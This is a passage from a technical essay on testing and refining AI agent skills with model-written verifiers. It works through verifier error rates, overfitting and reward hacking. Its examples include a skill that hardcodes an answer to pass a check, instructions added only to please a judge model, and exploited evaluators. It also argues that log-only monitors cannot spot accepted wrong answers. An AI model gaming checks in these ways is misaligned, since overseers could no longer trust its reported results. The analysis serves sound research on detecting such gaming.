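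Anyone with two models can measure the effect directly. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a suitable design for questions about medical images. Each verifier judges only answers known to be wrong, without being told which model wrote them, and the test is whether it accepts its own model's errors more often than other models' errors. The analysis also has to account for how lenient each verifier is and how plausible each model's errors are. Otherwise, a verifier that accepts nearly everything would seem to favour its own model. On present evidence, it makes sense to use the strongest available model as the verifier, and to prefer a different model from the generator's only if it is about as strong.

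### OpenSkill's verifier

OpenSkill addresses shared errors by looking for expected values outside the model. Yan and colleagues designed it for tasks without hidden tests, such as those involving a company's own billing data. It searches the web twice. The first search collects background for writing the skill, such as software documentation and common pitfalls. The second collects facts, which the paper calls anchors, for checking the result.

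For the second search, a small Gemini model with access to Google Search receives a prompt that asks for four kinds of fact:

- reference values that someone could compute by hand for small, well-known inputs
- properties of a whole dataset, such as its number of rows or the rule that a column sums to one
- ways to cross-check a result with another tool or library
- published examples with known inputs and outputs

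To limit overlap between the two collections, the prompt includes the first 4,000 characters of the background document and an instruction not to repeat them. Anything later in the document can still appear in both. Because both collections come from web searches by Gemini models, a widespread error on the web could also enter both the skill and its tests.

The verifier, a new session of the same model that wrote the skill, then turns the anchors into tests. It either takes an expected value from the anchors or recomputes one from the input files. Two invented tests for the water-meter report show the difference:

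```python
import json
report = json.load(open("report.json"))

def test_february_recomputed():
    # two readings from the input file: 38912 - 38640
    assert report["M-17"]["2026-02"] == 272

def test_household_limit():
    # from a regulator's published usage figures
    assert max(report["M-17"].values()) <= 4000
```

The second test would catch the 60,140 units from the replaced meter. The first would miss them, even though its expected value is exact, because it checks a month in which nothing went wrong. Yan and colleagues ask the verifier to test for exact equality wherever possible. This makes results repeatable, but it risks repeating the problem in the exoplanet run, where a less accurate reference value led to the rejection of a better answer.

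When a test fails, a classifier decides whether the skill has a bug, such as a wrong variable, or lacks knowledge, such as an unknown parameter. For a bug, the generator gets only the diagnosis. Missing knowledge triggers another web search, up to three per task, and the generator gets the result along with the diagnosis.

A web search could find the benchmark's answers, so the software removes the benchmark's name and its spelling variants from every query to keep the search engine from matching the benchmark's own pages. A query that describes an unusual task in detail could still lead to one of those pages. Yan and colleagues also searched the run logs and found no references to the hidden test files, but a page with a copied answer might not mention those files. Two firmer barriers are that the hidden tests and the reference solution stay outside the container where the agents work, and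 that the verifier never receives the generator's conversation or code.

The implementation differs from the formula in two ways. First, the verifier works in the generator's container and can open the output files, so its tests could simply describe the output. Second, according to the paper's isolation audit, the loop never runs the hidden tests while it builds a skill, yet the software uses "a single pass/fail bit" from those tests when it asks the verifier for deeper ones. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and using the bit conflicts with the paper's claim to work without supervision.

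### What a pass is worth

Yan and colleagues compared the verifier's verdict with the hidden tests in 84 cases, as many as there were SkillsBench tasks in the experiment. They print percentages, from which the counts follow:

| | Hidden reward above zero | Hidden reward zero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier passes the skill | 33 (39.3%) | 25 (29.8%) | 58 (69.0%) |
| Verifier fails the skill | 8 (9.5%) | 18 (21.4%) | 26 (31.0%) |
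| Total | 41 (48.8%) | 43 (51.2%) | 84 |

The paper's three summary figures come straight from these cells. Precision is the share of the verifier's passes that were right, recall is the share of successful skills that it passed, and agreement is the share of all cases in which the two verdicts matched:

```
precision = 33 / (33 + 25) = 56.9%
recall    = 33 / (33 + 8)  = 80.5%
agreement = (33 + 18) / 84 = 60.7%
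```

Overall, a skill has a 48.8% chance of earning any reward. After a pass from the verifier, the chance is 56.9%. A fail is more informative and lowers the chance to 30.8% (8 of 26). The verifier agrees with the hidden tests 60.7% of the time, compared with 49.5% if it assigned its 58 passes at random. The association is probably real (Yan and colleagues report p = 0.035), but it is weak, and 25 of the 58 skills that passed earned no reward.

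The paper is unclear about what a reward above zero means. An appendix says that every test must pass in all runs. If so, the average pass rate would be at least 48.8%, the share of tasks with a reward above zero, yet Yan and colleagues report 43.6% for the same model on the same benchmark. The figures are consistent if a task counts when at least one of its five evaluation runs passes. That standard is generous, but its effect here is limited, because the tasks above zero would then have to succeed in about 89% of their runs on average (43.6/48.8).

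Yan and colleagues also examined the 33 disagreements. Of the 25 wrong passes, 12 were near misses that satisfied 81% of the hidden tests on average. Another 11 had the right structure but the wrong content, such as a well-formed file of incorrect numbers, and averaged 52%. The last two, a chemical similarity search and a code translation, passed none of the hidden tests. The near misses are weak evidence against the verifier's judgement of quality, but they are still failures on a benchmark that requires every test to pass.

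Of the eight wrong fail verdicts, three came from one or two overly strict tests. In the other five, the test suite broke and scored 0%, mostly on tasks poorly suited to Python tests, such as security patches and proofs. A loop should record a broken suite as no verdict, since otherwise the generator will try to repair a skill that already works.

These results seem at odds with the paper's other finding, that the verifier covers 88.9% of what the hidden tests check. Yan and colleagues randomly selected 15 tasks, with 135 hidden tests in total, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge, for each hidden test, whether at least one of the verifier's tests addressed the same purpose. It found a match for 120. The other 15 mostly guarded against cheating or required judgement about meaning, such as whether a set of categories was coherent.

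Writing a test that addresses a purpose is much easier than writing one that catches errors. In the exoplanet run, both suites checked the orbital period, so a judge would have counted that purpose as covered even though the verifier's first tolerance was far too loose. In the experiments with Claude, the judge was also the model that had written the skills and tests, so it may have judged its own tests leniently.

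Even if the figure is right, the verifier could still miss something in most tasks. The 15 tasks average nine hidden tests each, and a skill has to pass all of a task's tests. If the verifier covered each test's purpose independently with probability 0.889, it would cover all nine in 0.889⁹, or about 35%, of tasks. The gaps probably cluster in certain tasks, which would raise that number. The verifier's suites had a median of 3.4 times as many tests as the hidden ones, but most of the extra tests checked formats, data types and boundary values, which were usually correct in the wrong passes.

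A weak signal may still help a generator that has no better one. Yan and colleagues tested this with Opus 4.6 on SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning puzzles such as finding the spy. Without web search or a verifier, the skills scored 74.5%. Adding the verifier raised the score to 80.8%, adding web search raised it to 80.6%, and adding both raised it to 82.7%. But in another of the paper's experiments, the agent scored 81.6% on SocialMaze with no skill at all, so on this benchmark the verifier mainly undid the harm that an unchecked skill had caused.

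### Testing the tests

The agreement table needed the hidden tests, which a company with its own task would not have. It can still test a verifier if it can collect a few outputs that it knows to be right or wrong. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) recommends two measures for a test suite T:

```
RejectLegal(T) = correct solutions that fail T / all correct solutions
DetectFault(T) = faulty solutions that fail T  / all faulty solutions
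```

A good suite rejects little correct work and detects many faults. Reporting both rates matters because a suite that fails everything detects every fault. On the skills in OpenSkill's agreement table, the equivalent figures are 8/41 (19.5%) for correct work rejected and 18/43 (41.9%) for faults detected.

For the water-meter skill, someone could prepare four faulty reports: one that prints raw readings as consumption, one with a negative number where the dial rolled over, one with a missing month, and one with 60,140 units for the replaced meter. The original checker required a file, a whole number for every month and no negatives, so it catches only the negative number and the missing month. Adding a test that no month exceeds twenty times the meter's usual level catches the replaced meter too. But if the correct reports include a house with a burst pipe, the new test may reject that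 report, and only a person who knows the business can decide whether catching the replaced meter is worth that risk.

The correct examples used to test a verifier have to differ from the solution its author had in mind. In *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well models write executable verifiers, 16 verifiers imposed conditions that their tasks did not justify. Eight of them had been self-tested only on solutions that already met the unjustified condition. For a fix to the Django web framework, the verifier restricted which files a patch could change, and every sample solution changed a permitted file. The paper calls this confirmatory self-testing. Adding wrong solutions would not have exposed the problem, because a verifier can be right to reject a wrong patch even if the patch also breaks the unjustified rule.

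Overly strict conditions may be the more common fault in suites that people audit by hand. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects found while one suite was being built. Of these, 24 made the suite reject correct work and two made it accept incorrect work. OpenSkill made mostly the opposite error, with 25 wrong passes and eight wrong fails.

The same paper traces its wrong acceptances to a verifier that trusted a diagnostic in the candidate's own report without recomputing the value. A skill script that writes "all checks passed" into its output could cause the same error. The paper also warns against taking reference answers from the implementation under test, because they will always match its output. It recommends keeping a few hand-worked cases alongside the suite.

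Some tests check behaviour that the task never asks for. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes expected values that researchers obtained by running programs on inputs outside the written requirement. Even if the programs agree on such an input, their output is not a requirement. A test of the water-meter script on a six-digit dial would have this flaw, since the skill covers only five-digit dials.

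### Real tests with the details removed

Where a real test suite exists, a loop can give more than a pass or fail without asking a model to guess at the tests. It can run the real ones and hide most of what they print. Du and Pinckney (2026), in *Trace2Skill*, did this at NVIDIA for agents that write and repair chip designs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. (Ni and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated 2026 method, which distils lessons from many runs into one skill directory.)

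During a run, the agent may call a feedback tool up to three times, and only after an edit that compiles. The tool copies the agent's workspace, runs the hidden tests on the copy, and returns the verdict, the number of tests passed, the stage of the failure and a short hint. The test code and the reference solution stay hidden, but the agent still gets far more than a single pass-or-fail bit. On a Wi-Fi decoder task, for example, one agent learned that three of five tests had failed, and at which length setting.

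The skill improves over five generations, each with four versions of the skill and four runs per version. A GPT-5 session summarises what went right and wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes new versions from the best one, and the software picks the next parent with this score:

selection score = pass rate + 0.1225 × U

U is a detailed quality score between 0 and 1 that rewards partial progress, consistency between runs and the quality of the skill's text. One more pass in four runs adds 0.25 to the overall score, while U adds at most 0.1225, so U only affects the choice between versions with the same pass rate. This matters on hard tasks, where every version may fail all four runs.

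Du and Pinckney found that the progress part of U correlated strongly with passing the hidden tests (r = 0.90) across 96 runs from before any refinement. Some of that correlation is built in, since 40% of the base progress score measures progress on the verifier's own tests. This check also doesn't show whether the correlation holds once the software selects skills by the score.

For the main experiment they chose eight tasks that their unmodified agent had failed, and compared four conditions:

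| Skill refinement | Feedback tool | Runs | Pass rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 32 | 0.0% | 0 of 8 |
| No | Yes | 32 | 12.5% | 2 of 8 |
| Yes | No | 640 | 27.0% | 3 of 8 |
| Yes | Yes | 640 | 33.6% | 6 of 8 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two conditions with refinement, which had the same budget. In that comparison, the feedback tool added 6.6 points and three solved tasks. Those three tasks passed in 35, 11 and 1 of 80 runs, and the tool did not help on every task. Comparing the upper half of the table with the lower half is less safe, because 80 attempts per task give far more chances of a lucky pass than four. Du and Pinckney also counted passes from the refinement runs and did not test the finished skills in new runs.

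The logs contain some evidence against relying on an agent's own tests. On the Wi-Fi decoder, many failed runs depended on test programs the agent wrote, and these programs timed out or used different settings from the hidden tests. On a task to build a small processor, designs ran correctly in the agent's own simulation but failed to compile under the hidden tests. All 35 runs that passed that task used the feedback tool.

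## How a skill can pass its tests without doing the task better

A skill overfits its verifier when its score from the verifier improves but it doesn't do the real task any better. This can happen when a test is missing or wrong, the skill stores an answer, a weak skill passes by luck, or the skill picks up instructions that only help it pass.

### What counts as overfitting

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, offers a criterion that needs two measurements. Let Ĵ be the average checker score and J the average success by an independent measure, such as tests that somebody else wrote. Between one version t and the next, the sign of overfitting is

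Ĵ(t+1) > Ĵ(t) and J(t+1) < J(t)

One sign of overfitting to a checker is that its score rises while independently measured success falls. Wahi does not treat this as a full definition, because a checker can be fooled without this pattern appearing. The flaw may be there from the start. For example, the first draft of the water-meter skill scored 3/3 with a wrong total, so its score had no room to rise. Real quality may also stay flat. In a production system Wahi describes, an automatic change to a prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge model approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The change had added the judge's preferred vocabulary to the prompt, but the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

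The proxy gap, Ĵ − J, combines a skill's checker score and its real success into one number, which makes it easy to misread. A skill whose checker score rises from 0.60 to 0.95 while its real success rises from 0.40 to 0.60 has improved, even though its gap has widened from 0.20 to 0.35. Opposite errors also cancel out in the gap. OpenSkill's verifier made 25 wrong passes and eight wrong fails across 84 skills, which leaves a gap of only 20 points. With 25 of each, the gap would have been zero even though the verifier was worse. Wahi therefore recommends reporting J and Ĵ separately, and subtracting the starting version's gap from the refined version's to see how much refinement added.

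One published skill trajectory meets the strict criterion. In *SkillEvoReg*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran SkillOpt, a method that repeatedly edits one skill document, for eight passes over 80 spreadsheet tasks. From the fourth pass to the eighth, accuracy rose by 5.0 points on the validation tasks and 7.5 points on familiar test tasks, but fell by 9.2 points on 40 tasks that asked for the same kinds of work in differently structured workbooks. The scores came from the benchmark's own evaluator, so the skill had overfitted to familiar workbooks, not to tests that a model wrote. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single trajectory. The skill did worse on 13 of the 40 tasks and better on five, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Nie and colleagues also measured the fall from the best of the eight passes, which exaggerates it.

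### Text, selection and weights

Most research on how models fool checkers studies training that changes the model's weights. Wahi compares weight training with two other ways of optimizing for a score: choosing the best of several outputs, and rewriting text that the model reads. A skill loop does both of these, because it rewrites the skill and selects the versions and runs that pass.

People can read a skill, unlike a set of weights, but they can't be sure from reading it how an agent will behave. A one-line instruction can change behaviour a great deal and a long addition hardly at all, so limiting the number of edits doesn't limit the damage. If a model misleads a checker in one conversation, only one answer is affected, but a bad rule in a skill affects every later run.

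Wahi finds no general ranking of the three by danger, even though weight training can change the most, and illustrates this with a small calculation. A system can produce five outputs of known quality, and its average quality is 0.31. One faulty checker overrates two poor outputs that are rare at first. Another overrates the worst output, which is also the most common.

| Way of raising the score | Checker overrates rare outputs | Checker overrates the commonest output |
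|---|---|---|
| Flexible, like weight training | Quality rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 | Quality falls from the start |
| Best of n outputs | Quality rises to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 | Quality falls from the start |
| Limited shift, standing in for a prompt | Quality ends at 0.60 | Quality ends at 0.04 |

The limited method does well against the first checker because it can't reach the rare outputs often enough to exploit them. It does terribly against the second because it could already reach the bad output. Wahi limited the method by design, so the 0.60 is not evidence of how safe real prompts are, and the paper reports no new experiments with language models. For a skill loop, the useful lesson is to look for errors that the generator already tends to make and the checker tends to accept, since finding them takes no unusual search.

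### A requirement that no test covers

Suppose the instruction for the water-meter report asks the agent to leave out homes that the utility has disconnected. The skill's script does this with a date filter, but the filter crashes on a blank date, so the script produces no report and all 12 of the verifier's tests fail. Those tests check the file, the months and the size of the totals, but not whether disconnected homes are left out. The generator deletes the filter, and the score rises from 0/12 to 12/12. The report now includes disconnected homes, and the utility bills them.

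If the loop includes hidden tests, a gap in the surrogate suite shows up when the suite keeps passing while the hidden tests keep failing. The five-decimal requirement in the exoplanet run was such a gap. Without hidden tests, someone can look for gaps by removing the skill's rules one at a time and rerunning the suite. If removing a rule changes the report but no test result, the suite doesn't cover that rule.

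A revision can also break something that used to work. Nie and colleagues look for this by taking a task that both the old and the new skill can do, altering it at the point the edit touched, and running both skills on the altered version. On one task about resolving software dependencies, the old skill scored 1.0 and the new one 0.8 after a change to a package boundary. They found 12 such regressions across their experiments. The altered tasks still need an evaluator with the right answers, so a company without hidden tests would have to supply one.

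### A wrong test that bends a correct skill

A wrong test does the opposite damage, since it pushes the generator to change something that was right. Say the utility in the water-meter example reads a meter weekly:

| Date | Reading |
|---|---|
| 29 May | 52,300 |
| 5 June | 52,365 |
| 12 June | 52,430 |
| 19 June | 52,495 |
| 26 June | 52,560 |

The skill's first rule calculates June's consumption as the last reading in June minus the last in May, or 52,560 − 52,300 = 260. A verifier that uses only the readings dated in June would expect 52,560 − 52,365 = 195 and report the correct figure as a bug. The generator can only pass this test by adopting the verifier's rule. The skill's score then rises from 9/10 to 10/10, but every bill leaves out a week of water use.

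The exoplanet verifier's rejection of the more accurate period was a false alarm of the same type, though the skill survived it. The signs of such a false alarm are a repair that contradicts the instruction and a single test that fails in version after version while the other tests pass. Both are easy to spot if the loop logs each diagnosis next to the change that followed.

### An answer stored in the package

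The generator works on one set of input files, and it can write what it finds there into the skill. After a diagnosis that April's figure for meter M-17 should be near 350, the quickest repair is one line at the end of the script:

```python
report["M-17"]["2026-04"] = 350   # fixes the failed check
```

The usual separation between sessions does not prevent a skill from passing its tests without doing the task better. In CoEvoSkills, all output has to come from functions in the skill, but a function can return a constant. The package that Liu and colleagues give a fresh agent may also contain anything its author worked out while solving the task.

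Hidden tests also miss a stored answer if they use the same input files. The stored number is correct for those files, so the fresh agent passes and the skill counts as improved. The skill fails when the utility sends next month's readings, so the only decisive check is to test it on different inputs. Whether storing the answer counts as cheating depends on what the skill is for. A skill that has to do one task once may as well contain the answer, but most people who write a skill want to use it again.

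Reading the package also helps reveal overfitting, since general instructions should not contain meter numbers, dates or expected results. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) lists two other forms of overfitting, branches hardcoded case by case and settings copied from the local environment of a single failed attempt. Nie and colleagues counted such features automatically. Between the fourth and eighth passes of their spreadsheet run, strict lines rose from 40 to 78, conditional lines from 50 to 85, and matches for artifact-specific terms from 95 to 139. Rising counts alone are a poor warning sign, because they also rose steeply during the first four passes, while the skill was getting better at unfamiliar workbooks.

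Some stored answers look like general advice. In a test on multiple-choice mathematics questions, Nie and colleagues found that SkillOpt kept strengthening a preference for the option stating that a stronger result can be proved. This option was correct for 92 of the 217 test questions. Their own method weakened the preference, and its score fell by 4.8 points late in the run, with 85.7% of the decline on those 92 questions. The test questions were new to both skills, but the same option was often correct in the training questions too, so the preference raised scores even on held-out questions from the same source.

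### A lucky run

Suppose the skill tells the agent to "remove readings that are clearly wrong". The file contains one mistyped reading and one correct but unusual reading from a house with a swimming pool. An agent passes if it deletes only the mistyped reading and fails if it also deletes the pool house's reading. If four agents in ten pass, the skill succeeds 40% of the time.

A loop that gives it five independent checks and stops at the first pass will probably accept it. The chance that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or about 0.078, so the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.078, or 92%. Once in use, the skill goes back to succeeding 40% of the time. In general, a skill with true success rate s passes at least one of n checks with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ:

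| True success rate | One check | Five checks | Twelve checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 72% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 93% |
| 40% | 40% | 92% | 99.8% |

CoEvoSkills allows at most five hidden-test calls, and reSolve tries at most twelve candidates. The formula assumes that revisions don't change the success rate, because the concern here is that the number of tasks counted as solved keeps rising even when a loop's edits achieve nothing. If the runs tend to fail together, for example because every agent reads the same ambiguous sentence in the same way, repeated checks help a weak skill less than the table suggests.

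The published results suggest that some of this happened. Zhang and colleagues report that 75 of their 85 tasks (88%) reached a full hidden pass during refinement. When fresh agents later used the finished Claude skills five times each, the average pass rate was 71.1%. Even if the skills for the other ten tasks never passed, the 75 passed at most 81% of their later runs. Skills that had passed once therefore failed, on average, at least about one later run in five. Differences in set-up between the two stages may explain part of the shortfall.

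A pass was probably luck if the unchanged package gets different verdicts in new runs. A pass right after a trivial edit, such as a reworded heading, is also suspect.

### How much the hidden tests give away

Luck and leakage are separate dangers, and limiting one does little to limit the other. As documented, a CoEvoSkills run makes at most five pass-or-fail calls and stops at the first pass, so it can end in only six ways: a pass on the first, second, third, fourth or fifth call, or no pass at all. Information is measured in bits, and one bit halves the number of possibilities. The result of a run gives log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, if all six outcomes are equally likely, and less if they are not. If every call had a 40% chance of passing, it would give about 2.2 bits.

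A few bits of feedback are very little compared with the information in an answer. Version 4 of the exoplanet skill searched for periods between 0.5 and 15 days, and the hidden test required five decimal places. That leaves 1.45 million possible values, or about 20 bits, so five guesses would almost never include the right one. A few bits can still matter when the generator has already narrowed the choice. If it only has to decide whether a file is in millimetres or centimetres, one failed call may reveal the answer.

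Two details in CoEvoSkills raise the figure. When no version passes, the software may return the first draft or any of the five versions that it tested. Eleven outcomes are then possible, or 3.5 bits, although the extra information affects only the choice of package and never reaches the generator. The case study's mention of "75%" feedback would matter more. If the generator saw how many of four hidden tests each failed version passed, a run could go 1,365 different ways:

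| Feedback from up to five calls | Possible outcomes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| Pass or fail, best version returned | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Number of four tests passed | 1,365 | 10.4 bits |

Even ten bits would not be enough to specify the period. This sum leaves out the information that also gets through when people adjust the prompts after seeing benchmark results. Wahi likewise argues that summary scores in general carry information whenever they repeatedly influence what someone selects or when that person stops.

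Selecting the best of a few outputs takes very little information, but it can make a skill look much better than it is. A theorem that Wahi quotes limits how far choosing the best of n outputs can move a system from its usual behaviour. The distance, where zero means no change, is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.81 for five outputs. Moving from a 40% success rate to 92% takes a distance of only 0.61, which is within that limit. Someone who picks the best of five outputs keeps the good output, but a skill loop discards it and keeps the skill, which still works 40% of the time.

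### Writing for the checker

A skill may also come to contain instructions that serve only to raise its score from the verifier. For example, if the verifier includes a model that reads the agent's closing note and gives higher scores to notes that sound careful, then after a few rounds the skill could instruct agents to write that they have reconciled every total. Scores would then rise without the totals becoming any more accurate.

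This behaviour is often called cheating, but it doesn't require intent. A loop that keeps whatever scores well will keep a sentence that only helps the skill pass its tests, even if the generator added it in good faith. A generator could also do it on purpose. In CoEvoSkills it has at least some of the knowledge required, because it is told in its prompt that surrogate checks and then a hidden evaluation will follow once it declares the task complete. Wahi reports that on a suite of 47 contract-analysis cases, the pass rate was 100% when the evaluator was exploited, against a clean baseline of 68.1%.

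Text about tests, scores or reviewers in a skill is a sign of overfitting, as are phrases that echo the verifier's diagnoses. Wahi also describes canaries, which are test cases with deliberately wrong reference answers. Honest work should fail a canary, so a pass suggests that something has accessed the stored answers or that the scoring is broken. A pass should be investigated, because it can also come from coincidence or a badly built case. Canaries may also miss exploits that work only on some cases, and they have to be kept out of the main score so they don't distort it. Some exploits are easier to prevent than to detect. For example, an agent can't copy the stored answers if it can't open them.

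### When acceptance and errors rise together

In each of these cases the loop's own records show progress. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out how this happens in weight training. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model by rewarding each answer that an automatic checker accepts. They assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If p is the share of answers that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then

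correct answers = p × (1 − q)

The reward depends only on p. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 80%. If the wrong share rises from 10% to 25%, correct answers go up from 45% to 60%. If it rises to 50%, they go down to 40%, and the reward looks the same in both cases. Moya and colleagues show that training makes correctness fall exactly when

p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained as the checker accepts more answers.

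Their simplest example has one correct answer, one wrong answer that the checker accepts, and one that it rejects. Training raises the odds of an accepted answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it, because the model earns rewards only for answers it produces. If the wrong answer starts out more common than the correct one, its lead grows. Starting from 20% correct, 30% wrong but accepted and 50% rejected, their equations give roughly this path:

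| Accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 85% | 67% | 28% |
| 98% | 79% | 20% |

For most of the way, the model improves by both measures. Then correctness falls back to where it began while acceptance keeps climbing.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment made the shortcut as easy as possible, so it shows that the effect can be extreme, but not how common it is.

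### What carries over to editing text

A skill loop doesn't change the model's weights, so only parts of this analysis apply to it. The arithmetic still applies, because the acceptance rate p and the share q of accepted answers that are wrong can rise together in any process that has a checker. But skill verifiers, including OpenSkill's, also reject good work, so the total share of correct answers is p × (1 − q) plus the share that are correct but rejected.

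Reward climbs steadily in an idealised form of training that moves the weights in tiny, exact steps towards higher reward. Skill refinement doesn't guarantee this, because the generator rewrites the skill in one jump and can lower its score. The score can also fall when the verifier makes its tests harder, even if the skill hasn't changed.

It is also doubtful that refining text makes common errors more common, as weight training does. Suppose that each version a generator writes has a 0.1 probability of being correct and accepted, 0.2 of being wrong but accepted, and 0.7 of being rejected. If the loop stops at the first accepted version, it has an 83% chance of accepting one within five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). The accepted version will be wrong two thirds of the time, the same proportion as after one attempt. More rounds therefore produce more accepted errors without increasing their share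 of accepted versions. That share could grow if each attempt builds on the last. The CoEvoSkills generator keeps its whole conversation, so an early misreading may steer later versions, but nobody has derived a growth law for that.

The result that transfers best to skills is that training logs alone cannot show whether a checker has accepted wrong answers. Moya and colleagues imagine two cases with the same checker, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. If training starts from the same point and makes the same random choices in both, it produces the same answers, verdicts and updates. The logs are then identical, so no monitor that reads only the logs can tell the cases apart. The argument doesn't depend on the updates being changes to weights, so it also holds for any loop that revises a skill using only a surrogate verifier, even if the verifier rewrites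 its own tests and the loop runs for a hundred rounds.

Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the loop. Someone who knows that a household doesn't use 60,140 units in a month can rule out one of them by reading the report. Moya and colleagues got such information by auditing accepted answers, or checking whether they were really correct, and adjusted the training accordingly. Correctness on test prompts reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Their adjustment works on gradients and has no direct counterpart for text, but a skill loop can still use audits. Each hidden-test call in CoEvoSkills is an audit, since it checks a skill that the surrogate verifier has already accepted.

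## How scores change over the rounds, and when to stop

CoEvoSkills' published pass rate rises with more rounds, while OpenSkill did best on the SocialMaze puzzles with three rounds and worse with five or ten. These results support different advice on how long to keep refining, so it matters what each one measured.

### CoEvoSkills: 75% after five rounds

Zhang and colleagues plot the pass rate on their 85 SkillsBench tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6, against the number of rounds:

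| Point on the curve | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skill, for comparison | 30.6% |
| Round 0, a draft that nothing has checked | about the same |
| Round 2 | 44% |
| Round 3 | 63% |
| Round 5 | 75% |
| Curated skills, for comparison | 53.5% |

They conclude that the improvement comes from the loop, since the unchecked draft is worth nothing, and that the loop converges within five rounds.

The paper does not explain how it counts rounds. If the curve shows the tasks solved so far, a round can't be a hidden-test call. More than 60% of the tasks finished within two calls, so even if these included all ten tasks that never passed, over 48% would have been solved by then, but the curve shows 44%. The curve fits better if every pass through the loop counts as a round. In that case, 64 tasks would have passed by round 5, and 11 more would have passed later, including the exoplanet task in its sixth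 round, for a final total of 75. The loop would then not have converged at round 5.

On this reading, the curve also cannot fall. The loop stops working on a task after its first pass on the hidden tests, so the chart keeps counting that task as solved even if another run with the same skill would fail. Lucky passes alone would raise the curve, so the 71.1% that fresh agents later scored with the finished skills is a better measure of the loop's final result.

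The average task took 4.1 rounds and 2.4 hidden-test calls. Zhang and colleagues credit the surrogate verifier with letting about 40% of the rounds end without a hidden-test call. If these averages cover all 85 tasks, the loop made about 204 hidden-test calls, each after a skill had passed every surrogate test. Only 75 of those calls ended in a pass, so a skill with a perfect surrogate score passed the hidden tests about 37% of the time. Some of the failures probably came from fresh agents that misused a good skill.

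The ten unsolved tasks cluster at five or more rounds, and Zhang and colleagues infer that tasks needing many rounds are harder to solve. But the loop's limits alone produce much of this pattern, because a run that never passes continues until it reaches a limit, which takes at least five rounds unless the generator's context fills up first.

### OpenSkill: best at three rounds

Yan and colleagues varied the maximum number of rounds on SocialMaze, again with Opus 4.6. They tried 1, 3, 5 and 10, and the score peaked at 3:

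| Condition | SocialMaze score |
|---|---|
| No skill | 81.6% |
| Skill from web search, no verifier | 80.6% |
| Web search and verifier, up to 3 rounds | 82.7% |
| Web search and verifier, up to 5 rounds | 79.9% |
| Web search and verifier, up to 10 rounds | 78.0% |

After five rounds, the skills did slightly worse than skills that had not been refined against a verifier, and worse than no skill at all. The paper attributes the fall in scores to overfitting to the verifier's feedback.

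The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores, but its results for the six kinds of puzzle move in fixed steps, which allows a rough estimate of the sampling error. One moves in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 test puzzles, and the steps in four others suggest between 50 and 200. The average would then have a standard error of at least 1.3 points, and the difference between two averages would have a standard error of nearly 2. The drop from three rounds to ten, 4.7 points, is a little over twice that and probably real. The 2.8-point drop from three rounds to five could easily be chance, and so could the 1.7 points by which the score after five rounds fell below the score with no skill. The estimate assumes independent samples and leaves out the luck involved in writing a skill, which could only be measured with a second refinement run.

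One explanation for the fall is that OpenSkill, unlike CoEvoSkills, has no real verdict to guide its revisions. It stops when a skill passes all of the verifier's own tests, and it deploys the last version even if an earlier one was better. Raising the cap from three rounds to ten therefore changes only the skills that still fail those tests after the third round. Some of those failures are the verifier's mistakes, as were 8 of its 26 fail verdicts on SkillsBench, and the extra rounds give the generator more chances to damage a correct skill to satisfy a wrong test.

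The task may also be a cause. An agent without a skill already solves 81.6% of SocialMaze but only about 30% of SkillsBench, so a SocialMaze skill can raise the score only a little and could lower it a lot. A puzzle about finding a spy also has no data file from which the verifier could recompute the answer, and the verifier is unlikely to find the answer on the web.

The task type explains why all these scores lie so close to the no-skill score. It doesn't explain why ten rounds did worse than three on the same puzzles, and the missing verdict is the more plausible cause of that. Running one loop on one benchmark, with and without the hidden verdict and at several round caps, would settle the question, but neither group did this. A verdict is not enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues removed the surrogate verifier and gave the generator only the hidden tests' pass or fail, the score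 after up to five rounds was 41.1%, about the same as the 42.4% that an agent reached by just reading the background documents. Both figures come from single runs.

*Write, Execute, Refine* (2026) tested a different kind of task. It trained a model to revise skills using feedback from their execution, then evaluated the revised skills on BFCL, a benchmark in which models have to call software functions correctly. The average score rose from 67.3% with the original skills to 70.7% after one revision and 76.6% after two, then slipped to 75.3% after three. The final drop amounts to two tasks out of 150. Scores stopped improving after two revisions, but at least through the third they showed no sign of the decline seen in OpenSkill.

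### How two adapting sides can lose each other

Evolving tests against the thing they test is a much older idea than language models. In 1990 Danny Hillis bred sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. He bred test lists alongside them as parasites, and a list scored well if many networks failed to sort it. For lists of 16 numbers, this produced a network with 61 comparisons, one more than the best known. Without parasites, he had got 65. The parasites kept finding cases that the current networks got wrong, which is also the purpose of escalation.

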